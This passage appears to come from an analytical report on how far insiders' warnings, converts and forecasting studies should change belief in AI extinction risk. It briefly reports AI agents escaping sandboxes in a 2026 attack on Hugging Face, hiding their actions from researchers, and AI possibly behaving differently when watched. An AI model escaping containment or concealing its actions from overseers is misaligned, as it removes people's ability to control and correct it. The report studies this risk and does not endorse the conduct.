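His claims about his colleagues are easier to classify. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he wrote that Anthropic staff understood the risks well but felt locked in a race. Two current employees confirmed this. Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that more senior employees are more concerned.

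These statements seem to disclose existing views rather than show a change of mind. Hubinger had published his worries in detail ten months earlier, so his 10 percent estimate told his readers little new about his beliefs. The new information was his use of "we", which suggested that colleagues shared his worries. If most of Anthropic's senior researchers privately fear extinction, outsiders who thought only a few specialists there were worried should revise that view. But the statements come from two employees who both work on safety, so they can't establish what thousands of employees think.

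Coxon's account is also a reason for caution in generalizing from the disclosure. He said that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which seems to conflict with the OpenAI employee's memory that the attitude was always common there. The two may have known different teams, or used different standards for taking a danger seriously.

An older survey suggests that some fear of this kind was widespread well before anyone called it a wave. Nolan cites AI Impacts' 2022 poll of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When asked specifically about people losing control of AI, the typical respondent gave 10 percent. Most respondents worked outside the leading companies, so the poll can't tell us what Coxon's colleagues thought, but an estimate like Hubinger's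 was not unusual among researchers four years before it made the news.

### The employees' letter, and one former sceptic

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools that would make it possible to slow automated AI development deliberately. Signing alongside hundreds of others makes it easier for people to disclose views they already hold. But the letter is poor evidence that signers changed their minds, because a signature doesn't show when the signer became worried or how worried they are. Someone who puts AI risk at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both want these tools.

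The letter is about policy, and the tools it asks for would be useful even to someone who hoped never to slow anything down. A reader can infer that concern is common enough inside the companies for 1,300 people to sign the letter.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who writes about AI and power, changed his mind much more clearly. By his own account he was prominent in the sceptical camp, and in 2022 he argued the question at length in public with Amanda Askell, who now works at Anthropic. In a statement quoted in the forum post about Pachocki's essay, he said repeated evidence since GPT-4 had shown that people like her were right about the danger of losing control and people like him were wrong. He still doubted that AI would cause human extinction, which he attributed mostly to a prior belief in human resilience.

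Lazar fits the first two premises better than any of the laboratory employees. He held the opposite view, there were witnesses, and he said which part he had given up. His work on the present harms of AI companies gave him some reason to resist changing his mind. But everyone else has seen the evidence he cites, and he spoke when many people were making similar admissions. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, had just admitted to holding back some of his own concerns. Ball was disclosing a view he already held, while Lazar's reply described a change of mind, but the forum post presents both as parts of a single cascade and urges more people to join.

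Some people changed their minds and disclosed an existing view at the same time. A pseudonymous writer quoted in the same post had been extremely worried for years but had said little, partly for the sake of their own health. They had also been relying on a hope that models would pick up good character from human writing, until the attack on Hugging Face in July ended that hope.

### What insiders stand to gain or lose

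An employee who says that her company's product might kill everyone appears to be speaking against her own interest. The warnings did give the companies' opponents an argument. When Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, he pointed out that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. Coxon urged other researchers, who are the companies' most valuable staff, to consider whether to continue. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and warnings that frighten regulators can lower a company's valuation.

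Sceptics see the same statements as advertising for a powerful product. Coxon denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt". But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that on about the day people were reading Pachocki's essay, OpenAI also published an account of how AI was speeding up the company's research, with agents doing three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers. That week the company also told journalists about a mathematical breakthrough and a new model in training that was significantly more powerful than Astra. An investor could take the essay and these announcements together as a reason to invest.

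The two readings apply to different sentences, much as the Supreme Court separated the parts of Harris's confession that damaged him from the parts that didn't. "Our systems will soon be superhuman" helps to sell those systems, so it deserves little extra credit for coming from an insider. "We can no longer rely on our main way of checking what they intend" doesn't help to sell anything, and neither does Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence or Christiano's complaint that amateurs had got into OpenAI's code. These admissions concern alignment and containment, where outsiders have the least information of their own.

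Even damaging admissions can involve less sacrifice than they seem to. Companies that sell shares in the United States must list the risks to investors, possibly including existential ones, so an employee who describes those risks a few weeks early may reveal little that the company wouldn't soon have to disclose.

A third possible motive is to protect an existing lead. A Chinese commentary republished by 虎嗅网 argues that international coordination, outside audits and compulsory safety standards would write the leading companies' advantage into law, since anyone who is behind when everybody slows down stays behind. It also argues that Pachocki contradicts himself in his essay by saying both that OpenAI must pursue self-improving AI to stay at the frontier and that everyone should slow down. The commentary predicts that only the first will happen. Whether OpenAI slows down is a fair test of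 his sincerity, and the company can pass it only by holding back a model when it would lose something by doing so. The commentary is not neutral either, since it concludes that China should keep to its own pace and ignore American fears.

The suspicion applies less to Christiano. He says he owns no shares in OpenAI, and the pause he wants would bind OpenAI and Anthropic first, while their competitors caught up. But he sits on a committee that becomes more important as the danger grows, and one critic expected the appointment to make him less willing to speak plainly about AI companies. These pressures push his public estimate of the risk in opposite directions, so a reader can't correct for them without knowing which is stronger.

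## What happens when concerned and sceptical forecasters argue

Most of the people described so far attracted attention because they changed their minds or spoke out. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, twice recruited people who disagreed about AI risk, recorded their estimates, gave them reasons to argue, and recorded their estimates again. It chose them before anyone could know whose estimates would change, so its studies avoid the selection problem in the fifth premise.

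### The persuasion tournament

The first study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 169 forecasters. About half were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting short-term events, mostly political ones. The others were experts on AI or on other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded both accurate predictions and written explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate, so everyone had a reason to share their best arguments.

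The arguments did little to change the forecasters' views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The experts also gave higher figures for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI. The two groups' forecasts were often close on shorter-term questions. For example, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035.

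Critics blamed the tournament's design. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, said he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, so he wasn't ready to argue with them. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, saw discussion decline over the months. If these critics were right, the superforecasters remained unconcerned because nobody made a good case for concern.

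### Eight weeks of paid argument

The institute designed its second study partly to test that explanation. The study was an adversarial collaboration, a structured attempt by people who disagree to find out why. It ran in April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version of the results as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates" (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, came from the tournament. All had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent and had explained their reasoning well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected each to give a figure above 10 percent. It found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Neither group was a random sample,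 so the study doesn't measure how often sceptics in general become concerned.

The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. They also argued in writing on a private forum.

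Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is narrower than this report's definition of AI risk, because it excludes a future in which AI permanently ruled over billions of people.

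| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they hardly moved. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The concerned group seems to have moved somewhat towards the sceptics, since six lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. But the six mostly gave reasons that had little to do with what the sceptics had told them.

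Three forecasters said that governments and the public had taken AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 than they had expected. One cut their estimate from 60 to 30 percent, partly because of a public statement by "most of the leading figures", probably the one-sentence warning about extinction that Hinton, Bengio and others signed in May 2023. If so, the warning helped lower this person's estimate by making a response to the danger seem more likely. Another had thought harder about regulation, which the sceptics often raised, so the debate may have influenced them.

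The fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. The fifth had moved some probability from extinction to AI takeover, which lowers the figure in the table but may leave AI risk as high as before. The sixth gave no reason.

Small changes are common in studies of this kind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no and 41 percent said it was complicated.

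### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might not have understood each other's arguments, or they might have differed in what they expected by 2030, in what they expected in the longer run, or in their general outlook on the world.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the lists largely matched. The sceptics could explain why alignment is hard, why a capable system might seek power whatever its goal, and why competing companies might be careless. The concerned forecasters could explain that killing everyone is difficult, that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and that most of the case for concern is theoretical.

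A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that survival would require many things to go right.

The omission matters because the two ways of dividing up the future give very different answers. Suppose a sceptic thinks extinction requires five separate failures, each with a 25 percent chance. The chance of all five is about 0.1 percent. Someone else thinks survival requires five separate successes, each with a 95 percent chance. The chance of all five is about 77 percent, which leaves a 23 percent chance of catastrophe. These results are close to the two groups' medians, even though neither person was extreme about any single step. A sceptic could know every argument about alignment and still assume that things go well unless a long series of events prevents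 it.

The researchers considered how the two groups' general outlooks differed. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned tended to start from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The researchers thought these differences were fundamental but didn't measure how much of the disagreement they explained. One reader asked whether the concerned also trusted long theoretical arguments on other subjects, since trusting them only on AI could be special pleading.

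Readers also disagreed about what to conclude from the sceptics' steady forecasts. One argued that a complicated argument is probably not good enough if it fails to move smart people with good forecasting records. This reader would have seen things differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to even 1 or 2 percent. The same reader thought safety researchers had more reason to be biased, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory, while a sceptic can just say that it has never happened before.

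The sceptics' unchanged views are reassuring only if they would have changed their minds had the risk been high. Many of them said they wanted real demonstrations of danger and gave little weight to theory. Eight weeks of reading and discussion probably wouldn't have persuaded such people whether the risk was high or low, so their unchanged views are little evidence either way.

### The questions that would change their minds

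To test the second explanation, participants suggested about 250 events that might change their estimates, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. The researchers chose 33 for quick forecasts and four for longer ones. For each event, participants estimated the chance that it would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The researchers could then work out what each participant's estimate of catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

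For example, suppose someone puts the risk at 25 percent, gives an event a 20 percent chance, and would lower her estimate to 6 percent if it happened. Her current estimate has to be the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is, so 0.25 = 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.8 × x. That gives x = 0.2975, which means her estimate should rise to about 30 percent if the event doesn't happen.

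The table gives each group's median answers for some of the events.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Concerned estimate if it happens | Sceptical estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% | 1% |
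| Superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction | 40% / 20% | 25% | 0.75% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Among possible events by 2030, the most informative for each group was a change of mind by people it trusted. The median sceptic would put the risk at 1 percent if superforecasters became worried and at 0.02 percent if they didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 50. The median concerned participant would put it at 28 or 17 percent depending on the outcome, a ratio of only about two.

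If the five alignment researchers became much less worried, however, the concerned would cut their odds to less than a seventh of what they would otherwise be, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates at all. A sceptic called Gus (the study uses aliases) explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". One of the five, Paul Christiano, has if anything become more worried since then.

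The participants therefore gave most weight to changes of mind within their own camp. This fits models of biased advisers, in which people learn most from an adviser who shares their leaning. It also gives less reason to hope that a famous convert will persuade the side he has joined or the side that never trusted him. The researchers think participants treated these changes of mind as signs of important new evidence, and did not mean that they would simply follow their friends.

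The question most likely to reduce disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by the end of 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Yael, a concerned participant, put the risk at 22.9 percent, and would rise to 30.5 percent if evaluators found these abilities and fall to 19.4 percent if they didn't. Blake, a sceptic, would stay at about 0.2 percent either way. The gap between them, 22.7 percentage points, would therefore widen to about 30 points if evaluators found the abilities and narrow to about 19 if they didn't.

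Yael gave the finding a 31.5 percent chance and Blake gave it 15 percent. Using a compromise of about 22 percent, the researchers expected the gap to shrink by roughly one point, or 5 percent of the disagreement. Using Yael's probability, it wouldn't shrink at all on average, because the possible rise and the possible fall would cancel out. The expected narrowing therefore comes entirely from Blake's greater confidence that evaluators will find nothing, and nearly all the change would be in Yael's forecast.

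No single event generally explained more than about 5 to 10 percent of the disagreement. Combinations of events might have explained more, but the researchers didn't ask about them. The AI agents that escaped containment in 2026 are somewhat relevant to the METR question, but an escape doesn't settle it, because the question requires evaluators to find all three abilities.

People may also be poor at predicting what would change their minds. The concerned often said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs that spring because of the political response to AI. The researchers also asked how two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would affect the risk. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the incidents would raise it to 37 percent. When the researchers asked for about an hour's thought,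 the median answer was 17 percent, perhaps because such incidents would provoke a strong response. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation had more support. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the sceptics putting the probability at 90 percent and the concerned group at 88 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said it never would.

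The sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. AI might master most mental work but still need people for many uncommon but important tasks, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might take much longer to match what human bodies can do. Useful training data might run short, or people might decide not to deploy AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20 percent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, while the median concerned forecaster gave 4 percent.

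At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in human well-being because of AI.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

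The figures are medians of separate answers, so the columns don't add up exactly. The concerned group expected most of the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium. In *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), 80,000 Hours' main lesson from the research was that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over a thousand years.

The agreement covers less than it seems to. It depends on including outcomes that most people would survive, and no one has a record of forecasting over centuries. The two groups remained far apart on extinction this century. The concerned gave a 12 percent chance that AI would deliberately cause it by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02 percent. The sceptics were more worried than the concerned about people misusing AI. They gave a 4 percent chance that misuse would cause a severe fall in well-being by 2100,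 while the concerned gave 2 percent.

The million-year definition of collapse doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the concerned group said 32 percent and the sceptics said 1 percent. The sceptics' answer was about eight times their figure for an existential catastrophe, so the survival of a remnant mattered to their forecasts, but the two groups were still 31 percentage points apart.

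Some sceptics did not find their own estimates reassuring. One called a 1 percent risk "a high risk", and another thought a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25 percent chance. The two groups agreed more about what to do than their probabilities alone would suggest.

### Which forecasts have come true

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the mathematical olympiad.

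| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes weren't independent, because rapid improvement in language models was behind all of them. Together they favour the experts' view of AI progress by something closer to one of these ratios than to the 65 to 1 or so that multiplying all four would give.

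The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. The superforecasters had predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts had predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

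The institute found no meaningful correlation between how accurate people had been and how high they rated the long-term risks. The results so far don't show that either the concerned or the sceptical group forecasts better.

Newer forecasts about AI have had larger errors. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, compared predictions with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Some of the predictions came from the institute's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and things they promised within six months tended to take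 six to 18 months.

Todd, a member of the panel, made large errors himself. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted a lower score, but AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a great open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

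Some forecasters were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a survey about the state of AI at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The median was fairly close on most of the other tests, although it was 20 points too low on Cybench. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

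### Why errors about progress don't settle the risk

People who were wrong about AI's progress are not necessarily wrong about its dangers. The median sceptic in the 2023 study already gave powerful AI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100. If such a sceptic thinks catastrophe is possible only if powerful AI arrives, her 0.12 percent estimate implies a 0.13 percent chance of catastrophe given that it does (0.12 divided by 0.9). If recent progress made her certain that it would arrive, her estimate would therefore rise only from 0.12 to 0.13 percent.

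In 2023, the participants expected their views on AI risk to change little if AI solved novel mathematical problems. The median sceptic's risk estimate would be 0.12 percent instead of 0.10, and the median concerned participant would be slightly less worried than if AI didn't solve them. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, so a sceptic who sees this as no reason for alarm is being consistent with the 2023 forecasts.

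The speed of AI progress could matter much more than whether advanced AI eventually arrives. Many sceptics were counting on progress being slow. One of them, James, said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. If AI that James had expected in 2250 now looks likely by 2050, some of the danger he placed in later centuries belongs in this one. In the survey about the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome at 7.6 percent before 2100 and 30 percent overall. If all of that risk fell before 2100, their figure for this century would be about four times as high.

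Underestimating AI progress undermines a sceptic's low estimate of catastrophe only if that estimate was based on timing. Other sceptics thought AI would have no motive to kill everyone or would find it too difficult, and a high score on a mathematics test is hardly evidence against either view. If a superforecaster badly underestimated AI, readers therefore need to know why that person's estimate of catastrophe was low.

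The absence of a catastrophe so far is also only very weak evidence against the concerned group's estimate. Their 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, if spread evenly over the years from 2023, implies about a 99 percent chance of getting this far safely. The sceptics would have put that chance at almost 100 percent.

### What the rival forecasters in Asterisk accept

The writers who published the statement of common ground in Asterisk in November 2025 had the same kind of disagreement. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did.

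The two sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do virtually everything people can, and that it would stop being normal if it reached that point soon and companies used such systems. Their estimates of when it will reach that point differ by decades. Beyond transparency and audits, they also agree that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure, that governments need more people who understand the industry, and that a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research inside a company would be dangerous.

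Both sides also expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests soon while still failing at some everyday tasks, so the near-perfect result on FrontierMath does little to decide between them, though it surprised other forecasters. By Todd's account, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, and the largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with the $38 billion the scenario had predicted. But AI has had no large effect on growth or employment, as the other side would expect, since it had always said that the economy would absorb AI slowly.

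The sceptics in Asterisk, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, should be easier to persuade than the sceptics in the institute's study. They have already accepted that very capable AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, so strong evidence that it will arrive soon would remove one of their main reasons for calm. They would still trust safeguards more than the concerned side does. The institute's median sceptic had already accepted in 2023 that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, but still put the chance of catastrophe at about one in a thousand.

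## Counting the people who did not change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute could count the sceptics who remained unconcerned because it had recruited them before the debate began. Nobody has a similar list of sceptics to compare with Walter. Sceptics who kept their views are also evidence, but the newspaper that reported Walter's concern did not report how many others had looked at the same evidence and kept their views.

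A sceptic like Walter announces concern with probability 0.40 if the risk is serious and 0.05 if it isn't, so he remains sceptical with probability 0.60 if the risk is serious and 0.95 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for a sceptic who doesn't change his mind is therefore 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, which is weak evidence against serious risk. It takes between four and five such sceptics to offset the evidence from one who does change his mind.

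Suppose there are ten sceptics like Walter and each judges independently. The combined ratio is 8 for every convert multiplied by 0.63 for everyone else:

| Converts out of ten | Combined ratio | Reader who started at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 3 | 21 | 70% |

A reader who is 10 percent confident that AI risk is serious, and who hears only about one convert, becomes 47 percent confident. If she also learns that nine other sceptics did not change their minds, her confidence should drop to 1.4 percent. One convert in ten is much closer to the one in twenty expected if the risk were not serious than to the roughly four in ten expected if it were.

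The same calculation applies when someone becomes less worried. The probability that Ines would say she had stopped worrying is 0.05 if the risk is serious and 0.20 if it isn't. If one of ten people like her stops worrying and nine keep warning, the combined ratio is 0.25 × 1.19⁹, or about 1.2. The reader should become very slightly more worried, because we would expect two of the ten to have stopped worrying if the risk weren't serious.

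These totals depend heavily on assumptions about the nine people who did not change their minds. They count fully only if they could have changed their minds, and some may never have looked into the subject. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. If five of the nine had ignored the subject, their lack of concern has a ratio of one, and the total rises from 0.13 to 1.3. If all nine instead relied on the same evidence, such as one colleague's rebuttal, they count as roughly one person, and the total is about 5.

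### Three winners of one prize

People often do a small version of this count with the 2018 Turing Award winners, Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun. LeCun had said that the people terrified of human-level AI are rarely those who build AI models. In an article and video script, the forum writer jai replied that both of LeCun's co-winners were worried, and so were the heads of the leading laboratories. That is a good answer to a claim about who is worried, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

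With Walter's figures, two converts and one unmoved sceptic give a likelihood ratio of 8 × 8 × 0.63, or about 40, if the converts are independent. That would raise the reader's probability from 10 percent to 82 percent. If Hinton and Bengio count as one convert, because they are friends who saw the same models, the ratio is about 5 and the probability rises to 36 percent. The right answer is probably between the two, but this assumes that Walter's figures fit all three men, which is doubtful.

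Three people are also too few, because the ratio depends on who is chosen. Many lists of the field's founders would include Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning whom the journal *Science* has called the most influential computer scientist. In an October 2026 interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he called superintelligence a science-fiction term. A list of Hinton, LeCun and Jordan gives a ratio of 3.2, and adding Jordan to the three laureates lowers their ratio from 40 to 26. The prize committee picked the laureates without knowing how they would split, but people who cite them now know how they split and could have picked another group.

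The count also assumes that LeCun was as open to persuasion as Walter. If he would have announced concern with probability 0.10 if the risk is serious and 0.02 if it isn't, then his not changing his mind has a likelihood ratio of about 0.92, which is very weak evidence that it isn't. How much his lack of concern should reassure anyone depends on his reasons and on what would change them.

### Why LeCun is not worried

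LeCun's position has not changed through the events that alarmed others. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

The first is technical. At Davos in January 2026 he argued that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. He said language is easy, which is why models can pass the bar exam while nobody has a domestic robot. To act sensibly, a system must predict the effects of its actions, which requires a "world model", an internal picture of how things behave. He doesn't think training on text can provide one. If he is right, today's models are neither close to being dangerous nor a good guide to the systems that might be.

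At a meeting in Seoul that October, he said that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so a system able to dominate humanity can't suddenly appear. He also said that developers can tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, and that with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to inews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026), a Korean news report. The comparison with jets deserves to be taken seriously, because nobody proved that jet travel was safe before building a jet. Engineers found the faults as they went, and flying became very safe.

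This also explains how LeCun interprets the July attack on Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. They were supposed to be in sandboxes (sealed test environments), but he called these "leaky and horribly designed". On this view, the attack is evidence of bad security but not of machines having goals of their own.

In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. AI research mainly requires those two skills, and Christiano fears that automating it could make progress sudden. LeCun could answer that systems without world models will stall even at AI research, but his argument for gradual progress depends on that answer being right.

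The comparison with jets assumes that engineers will see the failures and survive them. An AI system, unlike a jet, might also behave differently when an inspector is watching.

LeCun's account of the July attack explains why the agents broke in, but not why they would hide their actions from the researchers, as Hinton says they did. He called the incidents "totally preventable", but that assumes competent people, and in the same interview he said that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had just given the same problem as a main reason why AI might do great harm. A reader can therefore accept LeCun's diagnosis and become more worried about containment.

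LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is developing world models as an alternative to language models, so his company benefits if investors lose faith in them. However, he says his view of language models had already made him unpopular at Meta. His company's success would also weaken his argument, because he calls world models "the next AI revolution" and expects human-level intelligence to need them. If AMI Labs succeeds, he will have removed his own technical reason for calm, leaving only the arguments about gradual progress and engineering.

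He also blames the warnings on the "paranoia" of people influenced by effective altruism, a movement that has put much effort into AI risk. Like Bengio's theory of why sceptics are calm, this is a claim about people's motives and can't show who is right. But he also calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which is some evidence, from an opponent, that the people giving them are sincere.

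### What Bengio thinks they disagree about

While LeCun was still at Meta, Bengio argued that people exaggerate the split between them. Owen reports in *AI's existential risks* that Bengio said he and LeCun agree the danger is possible but differ over when it might arrive and whether industry can contain it.

LeCun's recent statements fit the first half of this fairly well, since most of his reasons are about timing and containment. He also seems to differ from Bengio on goals, because he thinks tuning works and the July agents merely followed instructions. The second half fits less well. Someone who calls an AI takeover science fiction may agree only that it is logically possible.

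Even if researchers disagreed only about timing and containment, their estimates of the risk could be far apart. Suppose two researchers both think there is a 50 percent chance that powerful AI would have goals nobody intended. One gives an 80 percent chance that it arrives within 20 years and a 50 percent chance that containment then fails. The other puts those chances at 10 percent and 1 percent. Their estimates of catastrophe within that period are 20 percent and 0.05 percent, a factor of 400 apart. Bengio thinks the mere possibility of such a grave outcome justifies caution, but that is an argument about policy and doesn't bring the two estimates closer.

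### A list made in advance

A proper denominator is everyone who could have changed their mind. Someone has to list these people before knowing who will, record each person's estimate of the risk, and later ask everyone on the list the same question. The results should show how many people raised their estimate, lowered it, kept it the same, or didn't reply.

For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom made a list that would suit a count of converts. In May 2013 they took the 100 most-cited authors in AI from an academic search engine, replaced those who had died with the next names down, and wrote to them. Because the list was based on citations up to 2013, it can't favour people who changed their minds in 2023. They also surveyed people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, most of whom did no technical work and many of whom doubted claims of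 easy progress, so a count of converts from that group would mean something quite different. But they surveyed each group only once, and counting converts requires at least two rounds of questions.

### What surveys of researchers found

The research project AI Impacts has run a series of surveys of people who recently published at leading AI conferences, and these are the closest thing to a denominator for the whole field. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019. Respondents estimated how likely it was that human-level AI, once it existed, would turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" in the long run. These estimates are close to a measure of AI risk, but they take the arrival of human-level AI for granted.

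| Year | Researchers contacted | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Even chance of human-level AI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,652 | 20% | 2% | 2060 |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |

The 2019 survey used different wording, so the rise from 2 to 5 percent may mean little. AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, also found a median of 5 percent.

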